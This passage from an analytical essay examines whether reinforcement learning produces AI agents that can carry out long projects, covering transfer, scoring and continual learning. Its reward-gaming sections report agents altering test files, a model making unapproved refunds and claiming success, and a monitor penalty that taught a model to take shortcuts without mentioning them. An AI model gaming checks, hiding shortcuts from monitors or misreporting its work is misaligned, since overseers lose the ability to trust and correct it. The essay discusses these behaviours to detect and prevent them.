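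Generating environments automatically may not solve this. He et al. found that a synthetic environment was worth about 0.7 of a real one when the two were mixed equally. Once synthetic environments outnumbered real ones by more than about nine to one, agents did at least 5% worse than with the same number of real environments.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Model's weights | Training environments | Imitation before RL | Average change on outside tests |
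|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 3 and 7 billion | One at a time | None | +3 points |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 billion | One at a time | In one of two versions | −10 points without it, −4 with it |
| *Agent-World* | 8 billion | 1,978 | 40,000 recordings | +20 points |
| Mehta and colleagues | 122 billion | 363 tasks in 27 categories | 3,000 recordings | +5 points |

Model size probably isn't the main reason for the differences. Going from 3 to 7 billion weights made almost no difference to transfer in Xi's experiments, and the largest gain in the table comes from a model with only 8 billion. A much larger model may still have more useful behaviors for training to strengthen, but no study in the table compared models of such different sizes.

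Variety is a better explanation. An agent can't rely on a list of valid actions if most of its environments don't provide one. Mehta and colleagues also found that training their model on the same 363 tasks a second and third time made it worse, which suggests new tasks would have helped more than further practice on old ones.

But the studies with varied training also had more uniform interfaces. WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI each have their own commands. Agent-World and Surge AI's tasks both use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and several of their outside tests involve similar tool calls. An agent that learns to write these calls correctly will score higher on all such tests even if it plans no better. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that developers often vary tasks and environments but keep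 the harness fixed, and proposes varying it too.

In *ToolSpace* (2026), models with 7 or 8 billion weights that had trained in many separate environments all scored below 10 on four sets of long tasks that required work across several environments. The paper concludes that the models had learned the form of tool calls, but not how to combine tools. Training on tasks that combined tools raised a 35-billion-weight model's score on one of these sets from 8.2 to 45.8. Most of this gain probably came from imitation, since RL added only 2.2 points to the model's average across the benchmarks. Long projects also require agents to combine tools, so practising each tool separately may not be enough to prepare agents for them.

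### An adequate experiment

An adequate experiment would vary the number of training domains and hold everything else fixed. A researcher might train copies of one model on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 domains, with the same total number of tasks, attempts and tokens. Each number of domains would need several random selections, because a single environment like BabyAI can distort a result. The tests would come from other domains, with unfamiliar interfaces and tasks of several lengths, and the people choosing the training tasks would not see the tests. The researcher would also train a copy directly on each test domain to calculate the transfer ratio.

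The main comparison should use RL without imitation, so that the skill can't come from a stronger model. Testing three selections of domains for each number of domains, at two model sizes, would take 30 training runs, plus the direct ones. If the transfer ratio kept rising with each doubling of domains, that would be strong evidence for the general claim. If it levelled off at 0.1 or 0.2, broad agents would mostly be collections of separately trained skills.

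Thirty runs would be very expensive with a frontier model, but its developer could learn a lot from one. For example, the developer could leave all spreadsheet tasks out of its usual post-training, then test the resulting agent on them. Comparing that agent with the ordinary version and with the model before post-training would give the transfer ratio for spreadsheets after training on everything else.

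## Tasks whose results are slow or hard to check

A developer can leave spreadsheet tasks out of training and still score them later, because a program can usually compare the finished file with a correct one. But no program can check within seconds whether a research plan was worth following or whether a company hired the right person. Projects that last months involve a lot of work like this, so the strong claim holds only if post-training also makes models better at it, either directly or through transfer from tasks that programs can score.

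### Why a program's score matters so much

RL needs a very large number of scores. One pass through K2-Horizon's 5,600 office tasks, with 32 attempts at each, requires 179,200 scores. Grading those attempts by hand at ten minutes each would take about 30,000 hours. A set of tests can score a program repair in seconds, and it normally gives the same work the same score.

Results also have to arrive quickly, because training works best on attempts from a recent version of the model. If training takes 200 updates, waiting 3 minutes for each batch of results adds 10 hours, while waiting 3 months adds 50 years. A developer can instead reward an earlier result that tends to predict the final one, such as a laboratory measurement instead of a clinical trial's outcome. But some drugs improve the measurement without helping patients, and training would reward an agent for choosing them.

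Quick, automatic scoring may be one reason why the acceleration that Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics.

Even in programming, tests check only part of what makes work good. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the maintainers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and judged none ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests needed an average of 26 more minutes of work, on tasks that had taken maintainers about 1.3 hours each. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Newer models do much better, but training a model only to pass tests still doesn't reward anything the tests leave out.

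### Other ways to score work

Developers have four main alternatives, which they often combine.

| Method | Main strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Written rubric (a list of requirements) | Splits a vague judgement into parts and gives partial credit | Work meets every requirement but is poor as a whole |
| Model as judge | Scores thousands of attempts cheaply | The agent learns to exploit the judge's biases, such as higher marks for length |
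| Human ratings | People recognise quality they can't define | Raters are slow, disagree with each other and miss errors in polished work |
| Check of the final state | Measures what the agent changed, whatever it reports and however it got there | Someone must know the right final state in advance |

A rubric can guide RL only if some attempts meet more of its requirements than others. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* compares successive models' attempts to write the code for one experiment, with a list of 14 requirements. Models before GPT-4o were so far from a correct program that their attempts would have scored almost the same. Later models wrote partial versions, which could be ranked by how many requirements they met. Some work that looks impossible to train on may therefore become trainable once models can do parts of it.

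Human ratings have a different problem, which is that experts disagree. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from researchers' preferences between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic looked for pairs on which researchers agreed, but still estimates that researchers match the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time. The benchmark has 92 pairs, so a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. This makes the benchmark precise enough to distinguish an expert from a model that is guessing, but not to detect small improvements.

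Random disagreement makes training slower without making it impossible. Suppose a judge picks the better of two attempts with probability $q$, and its errors are independent. The average training signal shrinks by a factor of $2q - 1$, so reaching the same precision takes about

$$\frac{1}{(2q-1)^2}$$

times as many comparisons. At $q = 0.77$, that is 3.4 times as many, which a developer could afford if the judge is a model. Consistent bias does more harm. If the judge always prefers the longer of two reports, extra comparisons only teach the agent more firmly to write long reports.

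METR argued in 2025 that if model judges can provide useful rewards for qualitative work, the gap between passing tests and producing usable work is less likely to be a lasting barrier. K2-Horizon's 11-point gain in office work doesn't settle this, because a language model awarded those points and the agent was trained to earn them. Measuring the improvement would require a separate judge, preferably people who use such office files in their jobs.

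### Checking records instead of messages

Checking the final state can replace human judgement for some tasks that look hard to score. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a test in which a simulated traveller who has booked a hotel suite for $1,450 asks the agent for a deluxe room instead. The company's policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the open model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money, marked the request as solved and told the traveller it was done. Someone who rated only the conversation might have given those attempts full marks.

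ThinkingBox is Microsoft's sandbox for testing and training agents on such work. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used it to build 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance and staff support. Each task has its own copy of a company's records, a set of tools, a policy and a simulated user, who reveals some facts only if the agent asks. When the conversation ends, a program runs $m$ hidden checks on the records and, in 30 of the tasks, on the agent's final message. The score is

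$$V = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_m,$$

where each $c_i$ is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails. A single wrong, missing or extra change therefore makes the whole score zero, but the agent may take any route to the correct result.

Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on every task. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 66.5% of attempts, but it succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of tasks. On the other tasks it succeeded about 36% of the time. Kimi K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but succeeded all 20 times on only 17.6% of tasks. The two models differ by 9 points in average success but by 30 points in the share of tasks a company could leave to them with some confidence. Many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the records, so neither the agent's message nor its tool calls would have revealed the failure.

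The same checks can supply the reward for RL. Kundu and Milletari trained Qwen3.8-27B for 50 steps on tasks outside the benchmark. Afterwards the model left the hotel booking and its payments untouched in all 20 attempts, and the number of tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107. This is good evidence that RL can make an agent follow policies more reliably, even with an all-or-nothing score. But the tasks are short, averaging four to nine actions depending on the field, and someone had to specify the correct records for each one, which nobody can do for a research plan whose best outcome is still unknown.

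### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

METR's November 2026 update included tasks whose results are hard to check. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The summary also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

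The two statements conflict only if the bar is a useful evaluation. It could be lower, such as a design a researcher would think worth revising. Newsroom America doesn't define the bar, so the safest conclusion is that the designs improved over the year but none was good enough for METR to want to use. That still supports the view that agents can improve at judgement, and Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on hard-to-score tasks more generally. But ratings like these aren't enough to estimate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

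In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Opus 5.5 in September. A programmer who misunderstands a function soon sees a test fail, but someone who gives a weak argument a high rating can only check it against the opinions of other people who have thought about the question.

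The difference between the two kinds of work can also appear within one model. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. Those mistakes matter more in longer projects, because an agent that optimises the wrong measure may work well for weeks toward a result nobody wants. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research and development projects lasting several weeks.

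### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents help the company's own researchers. Agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

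Ease of checking can't explain this pattern. Agents mostly failed at work on inference software, even though it usually comes with tests and speed measurements that give fairly quick feedback. They did well at deciding whether a training run is healthy, which takes some judgement. Complexity probably matters too, since a change to inference code may have to work with many other parts of a large system.

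The 46% figure seems far below METR's finding that the best public models complete 27-hour tasks half the time. Much of the gap could arise because METR times people who are new to a project. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that ratio applied here, a task listed at 27 hours would take someone who knew the code 1.5 to 5.4 hours, a range that includes OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks. The ratio comes from a small set of problems and the models differ, so this only shows that the two results may be compatible.

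Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. If they mostly delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, the success rate on all their two-to-four-hour tasks would be lower than 46%. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. A short correction after two hours may save an agent from wasting the next six, so the success rate with supervision is weak evidence of how long the agent could continue without it.

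### Choosing the next experiment

Agents have done much better on one kind of research judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing power for experiments.

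Efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, efficiency improves eight- to tenfold in nine or ten months, which would put the best model of December 2025 at about a quarter of the best expert's efficiency. Choosing experiments is a large part of research taste, so this is strong evidence that training can improve it.

The result is compatible with METR's because the tests give such different feedback.

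| Test | When the agent finds out how it is doing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Designing evaluations, METR | After it finishes, when staff score the design | Staff considered none useful |
| Rating philosophical arguments, METR | Not during the task | Below human performance |
| Delegated research tasks, OpenAI | Often during the work, from tests and measurements | 46% finished at two to four hours |
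| Choosing experiments, *TasteVal* | After each experiment | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |

In *TasteVal*, an agent that picks a poor experiment learns something from the result and can choose better next time. A separate agent does the coding, which also removes many failures of execution. OpenAI's agents had to both choose an approach and carry it out, which may be why quick feedback was not enough for them. The four tests differ in too many ways to show that feedback caused the differences in their results. A better experiment would give the same agent the same research tasks but delay the results of its experiments by increasing amounts.

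A developer could also train an agent on tasks like those in *TasteVal* and hope that its judgement carries over to slower work. *TASTE*, a post about this benchmark of research proposals, calls such transfer uncertain. It argues that models would probably be much stronger in general if gains on one hard-to-check benchmark transferred very well. This is only weak evidence against such transfer, because developers have had few hard-to-check benchmarks to train against. The post adds that a large collection of them would help developers select training methods whose gains carry over to held-out benchmarks.

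### How reward gaming stops improvement

Reward gaming means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the intended task. If an agent happens to find an exploit during training, RL makes the exploit more common, even if the agent wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

Suppose an agent repairs the invoicing program properly in 1% of its attempts, and in another 4% makes the tests pass by altering the test files. GRPO gives both kinds of attempt the same reward. If training raises both rates in the same proportion, the score can climb from 5% to 100% while the share of proper repairs rises only from 1% to 20%. Every attempt then scores 1, so GRPO has no differences in score to learn from and can't raise the share of proper repairs any further.

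Longer tasks can make this problem much worse. The agent in the earlier example gets each step right 80% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. Suppose it also finds an exploit in 1% of its attempts, however long the task is.

| Steps in the task | Proper success | Share of full scores that come from the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 3% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 46% |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 99.9% |

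The exploit barely affects training on 5-step tasks, but on 50-step tasks the agent learns almost nothing except the exploit. The actual shares will differ because real agents recover from some mistakes and some exploits are harder to find in long tasks. Still, the calculation is another reason to lengthen episodes gradually, since an agent that often succeeds without the exploit gets most of its reward for real work.

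The usual sign of gaming is that the training score keeps rising while the score on an independent check doesn't. In the invoice example, a developer could run a second set of tests that the agent can't reach, or ask a programmer to read a random sample of the repairs. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It notes that how often a model cheats can depend on the instructions in the harness as well as on the model's own tendencies. So if detected cheating falls after a developer rewords the instructions, that is weak evidence that the model itself has changed.

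The most direct remedy is to repair the environment. A developer can make the test files read-only, keep the answers outside the sandbox, and rescore earlier attempts after finding an exploit. Final-state checks like ThinkingBox's stop an agent from earning a reward merely by claiming success, but the agent can still earn full reward after making a harmful change that nobody thought to check for.

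### Penalising what a model writes

Another remedy is to penalise shortcuts when a monitor finds them. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning may include a plan to exploit a test, so penalising such plans seems natural.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who searched only the reasoning would have missed these shortcuts and could have mistaken the 61% fall in openly discussed ones for a success.

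Penalizing a model for mentioning shortcuts can teach it to take them silently. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 1 point but succeeds only 30% of the time, and mentioning a shortcut loses half a point. Honest work then earns 0.3 on average, an openly discussed shortcut earns 0.5, and a silent one earns 1. RL will favour silent shortcuts most strongly, because the penalty applies to mentioning a shortcut and not to taking one.

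Google gives the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy makes the developer more likely to see attempts at gaming, so it can then fix the environment. It doesn't prevent the attempts, and Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. Penalising shortcuts in the agent's actions is safer than penalising its reasoning, since the agent can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcuts. But if the monitor catches only some kinds of shortcut, training will favour the others.

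### Overseeing agents on long tasks

Longer episodes make oversight more time-consuming as well as more necessary. Ord guessed that an episode for a task of an hour or more would be about a million tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read that many tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. If an agent games 2% of its episodes, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has an 87% chance of reading at least one gamed episode, but the reading would take about 5,000 hours.

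People will therefore depend on other models to read most of the record and pick out what deserves attention. These monitors work better when the agent's reasoning describes what it is really doing, so penalising the reasoning during training may weaken the main tool for supervising the agent later. Monitors also need the agent's actions and the resulting changes to files and records, because reasoning can leave things out and, as the hotel booking shows, the agent's own report is not enough.

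Checks during an episode also help. An agent working for a month might delete a backup in the first week and produce a perfect result in the fourth, and a check of the final result could miss the deletion. Saving copies of the environment at regular intervals would let a reviewer find when a harmful change happened without reading everything before it. It would also make it easier to correct an agent that had chosen the wrong measure of success, as Mythos 5 did.

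Developers should keep at least one check out of training. If they reward an agent for satisfying every monitor they have, they can't tell whether it has stopped gaming the scoring or has learned to avoid detection. A separate check, such as an expert review of a small random sample, lets them compare the training score with the quality of the work each time they lengthen the episodes. If the gap widens, they should fix the scoring before training on longer episodes.

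## The argument that agency is different in kind

Sceptics who think running a project for months takes a different kind of ability have proposed four things current agents might lack: a way to cope when a problem stops fitting familiar patterns, instincts that people inherit, mechanisms such as long-term memory, and the ability to learn on the job. These are separate arguments, since a model might need no inherited instincts and still be unable to learn a job.

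### When familiar patterns run out

Ruthenis's argument in *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A language model can solve problems whose solutions were in its training data, and close variants of them, but little else.
2. A long project drifts away from those problems, until describing its current state takes a very complex combination of familiar patterns.
3. RL gives a model more patterns and makes it reliable in fixed environments, but doesn't teach it to cope without them.
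4. Therefore RL will make agents useful for slightly longer tasks, but won't produce agents that can run open-ended projects.

If models can solve only scattered problems and their close variants, a model should often succeed at one task and fail at a very similar one, even though any person who could do the first could do the second. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many METR tasks of similar length partly fit this prediction, but those tasks may differ in difficulty. In contrast, Surge AI's agent got better at programming after training on office work, though the two are not close variants.

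Ruthenis also pointed to the elaborate harnesses that developers build, arguing that if models had any seed of agency, AutoGPT would have brought it out in early 2023 just by running a model in a loop. This doesn't follow, because an ability can be almost invisible before training, as it was in the TravelPlanner study.

In the comments below the essay, Kokotajlo and Ruthenis agreed that general long-horizon agency was the main ability AI still had to gain. Kokotajlo thought models had probably been gaining it for years, and would keep gaining it as developers trained them in more varied environments. Ruthenis expected some transfer, but only to "fixed-horizon" agency, and compared agents to reasoning models. Ruthenis had expected reasoning models to discover a compact method of reasoning that worked for any length of time. Instead, each model seemed to reason productively up to some limit,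 and OpenAI had to scale up from o1 to o3 to extend it. Ruthenis expected agents to have similar limits, with each extension needing steeply, perhaps exponentially, more compute.

If the compute needed literally grew exponentially with the horizon, the past year's progress would be hard to explain. If each extra hour of horizon doubled the compute needed, going from 5 hours, roughly Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025, to 27 hours in November 2026 would have taken $2^{22}$, or about 4 million, times as much compute. No developer can scale up that fast. A milder version could still be true, in which compute grows in proportion to the horizon or to some power of it. Agents would then keep improving for as long as developers could afford the compute.

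### Checking Ruthenis's predictions

Several claims in *A Bear Case* are specific enough to check. Ruthenis wrote, for example, that software agents break down once a codebase becomes complex enough. In January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison thought that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 had crossed a line beyond which "a whole bunch of much harder coding problems open up". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* goes further, although its claim covers only software work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas.

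| Claim in March 2025 | What has happened since | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software agents break down in complex codebases | Agents often finish very large software tasks that are easy to check | Failed for checkable work |
| Game-playing agents get stuck in loops and escape only by accident | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored over 95% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games | Failed |
| Reports of AI innovating on its own will prove misleading or cherry-picked | An OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem | Failed |
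| RL won't generalise meaningfully beyond easily checked work | Agents have improved at some hard-to-check work, but transfer is often weak | Undecided |
| In the 2030s models will be very useful tools, but not broad agents | – | Not yet due |

The Navier–Stokes problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and carried a $1 million prize. It matters here because Ruthenis had written that the other predictions might no longer hold if AI solved mathematics. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's model found the result more or less on its own, but calls all AI mathematics so far "conceptually stale". Ruthenis means that the proofs combine known pieces by known methods, even when the work is too laborious for any person to have done. *AI in 2025* similarly called the previous year's results "in-distribution in the broad sense".

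A reply in the same thread, apparently by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, suggests a way to tell stale results from new ones. According to the reply, when a great mathematician does great work, other mathematicians may need weeks to build up the ideas needed to follow it, but experts in the field can see at once what a model did in its proof. Another commenter recalls mathematicians finding small conceptual insights in AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős. Ruthenis doubts that "stale" and "novel" are quite the right categories. AI solved more famous problems later in 2026, after Ruthenis wrote, and nobody can apply the claim to those proofs until mathematicians have studied them for new ideas.

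Even if Ruthenis is right about mathematics, it isn't clear how much that limits agency. Replacing a company's billing system takes months, but database designers worked out the necessary concepts long ago. One commenter disagrees, and estimates that well over 90% of their own intellectual work is conceptually novel. On that view, the limit would affect nearly every long project. But a model that couldn't do anything novel in that broad sense could hardly have finished the large software tasks that Redwood Research describes, so the claimed limit can only hold for a narrower sense of "novel".

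Ruthenis has also changed position on agents. In the 2025 essay, Ruthenis expected no broad agents from current methods, but in the 2026 post finds it plausible that those methods will lead to "somewhat-general researchers and engineers". Ruthenis now thinks RL in simulated settings can probably teach some of the skills needed to plan strategically and stay on track, but not the vaguer ones, which it may damage.

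The post also explains more clearly which long tasks are hard. A commenter had pointed out that successive Claude models got better at playing Pokémon, apparently without training on it. Ruthenis replied that the game sets the order of its subtasks and keeps the player from losing progress, so competence at each subtask is enough. On this account, a project is hard when the agent has to find a new way to divide up the work and notice for itself when it has gone off course. ARC-AGI-3 tests the first ability on a small scale, because its games come without instructions, but no month-long test of both abilities exists yet.

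### Work that can change hands

Another participant in the 2025 exchange attributed the difficulty to accumulated local knowledge rather than to the length of a task. Suppose Alice has been working on a project for months. If Bob, a clever newcomer, could take over at any moment after a short conversation and a look at her notes, this participant expects future models to manage the project too, however long it takes. On this view, models would fail at work where Alice has learned many connected facts about her company that Bob would need months to absorb.

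Ruthenis answered that few real projects are that easy to hand over, and that a worker may not know whether a given project is one of them. Even when short notes would be enough, someone has to recognise which facts to include.

In METR's study of its own code, maintainers were many times faster than contractors, which gives some idea of how much such knowledge helps. METR's standard tasks don't require it, so rising horizons on them show that agents are getting better at working as newcomers to a project. They provide little evidence on whether an agent that has spent months on a project would be as useful as a maintainer.

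### What evolution supplied

The argument from inheritance starts from the fact that people don't learn to pursue distant goals entirely from experience. Evolution favoured ancestors who could keep working at something until it succeeded, so children are born with a basis for later training. A language model begins with random weights and has to learn any equivalent from data. But text contains few step-by-step records of anyone pursuing a goal for months. Scientific papers, for instance, usually leave out the abandoned experiments. If both points are right, a model can learn only fragments of long-term agency from pretraining, imitation and RL.

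Some RL optimists accept the point about data. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says that no internet-sized body of text exists for complex agent tasks, so models must learn the necessary behaviour from scratch. He sees this as work for developers to get on with, but others see it as a bad sign. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares spending billions of dollars on worked examples by doctors and PhDs to building the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers wrote out experts' rules by hand. Millidge takes the need for such effort as a sign that models lack a core ability to learn. Patel adds that a person can learn to operate an existing robot remotely with very little practice, so the hardware is adequate, yet developers have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach a model to fold laundry.

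These examples show that models need far more data than people do, but not that the data is out of reach. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, which comes to less than a gigabyte, and only a small part of it can concern the pursuit of long-term goals. If that part were a megabyte, or 8 million bits, RL would need at least 8 million pass-or-fail episodes to supply as much, since each provides at most one bit. Moonshot used 51 million sandboxes to train Kimi K3, so the number alone is not an obstacle. It is less clear whether episodes of a few hours contain the right information. Natural selection acted on whole lifetimes, and a habit that helps only after months may never be rewarded in such short episodes.

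This argument differs from Ruthenis's in what it implies about remedies. If models struggle with long tasks because they lack records of long work, then training on such records should reduce the problem, but the problem should return on tasks longer than any recorded. Developers have begun to supply these recordings, as in K2-Horizon's mid-training and AREX-2's recordings of agents working for hours. But no published experiment varies the length of the recordings while holding their number and quality fixed.

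The T1 agent made much longer attempts after RL, which showed that plain persistence, at least, is easy to train. But the agent lacked judgement about which efforts were worth continuing. An inherited drive to keep trying would not have helped with that, so the argument is more convincing if evolution supplied a sense of when to give up.

### Missing memory and missing ways of working

In November 2023 Steve Newman, quoted earlier on how slowly an agent would learn from months-long projects, made a more concrete argument in a comment on the timelines dialogue between Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil. He considered a software project that takes a reasonably skilled person a week. He argued that such a project requires long-term memory and exploratory work, in which a person tries something, learns from the result and revises the plan, and that language models had no mechanism for either.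 Developers could add substitutes, such as a searchable store of notes or a program that made the model explore several lines of thought, but Newman considered these to be rigid, old-fashioned software that would break down in messy situations. He concluded that models would not manage week-long projects without something new.

Kokotajlo agreed that human-level AI would not arrive without progress on both mechanisms. But he thought a few years of tinkering might make the substitutes good enough, and said he would admit he had been badly wrong if four years passed without such progress.

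Three years later, agents still rely on such substitutes, including summaries, notes and second agents. The best public models have used them to reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and Redwood Research describes success on much larger tasks when the results are easy to check. Newman's prediction that substitutes would not be enough has therefore failed, or is very close to failing, for software that is easy to check.

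Newman may have underestimated the substitutes because he pictured them as fixed programs around an unchanged model, but post-training changed the model too. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks as it practises with notes and a command line learns when to write something down and when to try another approach. In the failed attempts METR's researchers read, o1 repeated failed actions far less often than GPT-4, although nobody had added a separate mechanism for exploration.

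### Learning on the job

Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current models can't do this by themselves. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes them as having two superhuman memories, the knowledge in their weights and the hundreds of pages in their context, but no way to move information from the context into the weights. When a conversation ends, the model loses what it learned there unless the harness saves it.

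Patel asks the question described at the start, why developers train models in advance for each tool if models will soon learn on the job. Some researchers answer that the clumsy training only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how to make models learn properly. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. Patel also argues that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make consultants' slides, so the effort companies spend on such skills suggests they don't expect models to pick them up unaided. But companies may also train these skills because customers will pay for them now, so the effort is weak evidence of what companies expect.

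Byrnes gave a more general argument in March 2026, aimed at models that learn by imitation.

1. Some systems learn by changing their weights over millions of steps, with later learning building on earlier learning. People learn in a similar way, and so did the programs that mastered Atari games.
2. A model that has finished training has fixed weights, so whatever it picks up afterwards has to fit in its context.
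3. In practice, the only way to find out where millions of steps of such learning lead is to carry them out.
4. Therefore a model can't acquire this kind of learning by imitating someone who has it.

Suppose a network watches a program learn the Atari game Breakout, from random play to mastery, over a million rounds of training. The network could learn to predict the next move of a beginner or an expert. Suppose we then freeze its weights and ask it to start as a beginner and improve as the program did. It would have to reproduce the effect of a million changes to the program's weights using only its context. A real network can't do that, although an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could, by considering every possible program and finding the one it was watching. Byrnes similarly thinks a model can imitate a person who has spent a month studying an established branch of mathematics,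 but not a person who spends years creating a new branch.

Byrnes says this conclusion doesn't imply that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. He also says it doesn't rule out a system that keeps training its own weights on new experience, since that system would be running a learning algorithm instead of imitating one. In later discussion he added that RL can't teach a model with fixed weights to learn this way either, because the fixed weights are the problem. He expects models to fail when their context is full of connected concepts that never appeared in training. He doubts that a closed group of models could invent useful concepts and train themselves on them, but says that remains to be seen.

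The argument is strong in extreme cases. No set of notes would turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert, and no context, however long, would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. Byrnes accepts that learning in context can stand in for a small number of weight changes. He thinks models might match what a sealed group of geniuses could do in a minute, but not what they could do in 100 years. A project of a few months lies between the two, and the argument doesn't show where the limit is.

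Much depends on what the worker has to learn. In the billing project, the new material is mostly facts, which a file of notes can hold. Patel's biologist has to learn how cells look on one laboratory's slides, which is hard to put into words. A model that reads images could keep a few hundred labelled examples in its context. A week-long experiment could test whether that works as well as a person's practice.

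### More context, better notes or frequent retraining

Responding to an earlier essay by Patel, from 2025, Lambert argues that continual learning requires building better systems around models, not inventing a new way to learn. He thinks language models won't learn as people do, but that with enough context and computing power the result will be indistinguishable from human learning. His main evidence is that people give models very little context. GPT-5 Pro estimated that everything ever published on *Interconnects* comes to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit into existing models, yet Lambert had never tried it. He expected systems to manage context much better in 2026 and to seem to adapt rapidly in 2027. He also concedes that such a system may fall short of the autonomy that AI companies describe as superintelligence.

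*Prosaic Continual Learning* puts more weight on notes that a model writes for itself, and expects them to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It reports that Kimi K2.5 treats an irrelevant note at the start of its context as important, while Claude ignores it. Supporters of this approach suggest training models to take better notes. A developer would give the model a task, let it write notes, give it a second task along with those notes, and reward it for success on both.

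A third reply is that the weights need not stay fixed. A commenter on Patel's essay suggests treating all the agents together as one learner. Thousands of copies would work in different companies, report which skills they lacked, and build training environments for those skills. The developer would then update the model they all share. Even if a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn something, 10,000 copies could collect that experience in a tenth of the time the person would need.

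This would suit skills that many workplaces need. It fits Patel's example badly, because only one laboratory prepares its slides that way and 10,000 copies can't practise there. The comment itself mentions war as a skill that agents couldn't learn like this. Companies may also refuse to let a developer train on their records. Fine-tuning a separate copy for each customer would avoid that problem, but teaching a model many new skills one after another can make it forget old ones.

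### Agents that work without resets

Until late 2026 there was little direct evidence on whether agents benefit from experience, because most tests erase everything between tasks. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) adapted two existing benchmarks to give agents one task after another in a single session, keeping the conversation and the agent's files. In GAIA2, a simulated smartphone with email, messages, contacts and a calendar, an agent did up to 20 tasks in a row. In SWE-Bench Pro, it fixed up to 40 problems in the same program. The tasks and scoring stayed the same, so the researchers could compare each result with the same task done in a fresh session.

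GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored, on average, within 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points of their results in fresh sessions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 points. Consistency fell more than average scores did. GPT-5.4's average on SWE-Bench Pro barely changed, but the share of problems it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

All three models wrote 20% to 60% less, and in the programming sessions they inspected about a quarter to a third fewer files because they already had information about the program. On GAIA2 they wrote small scripts and reused them in later tasks. One script fetched a user's contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, even if there were more, and the mistake carried over to later tasks. Attempts that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for attempts whose scripts checked whether they had everything. This is only a correlation,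 but one would expect this kind of error from an agent that relies too much on its old notes.

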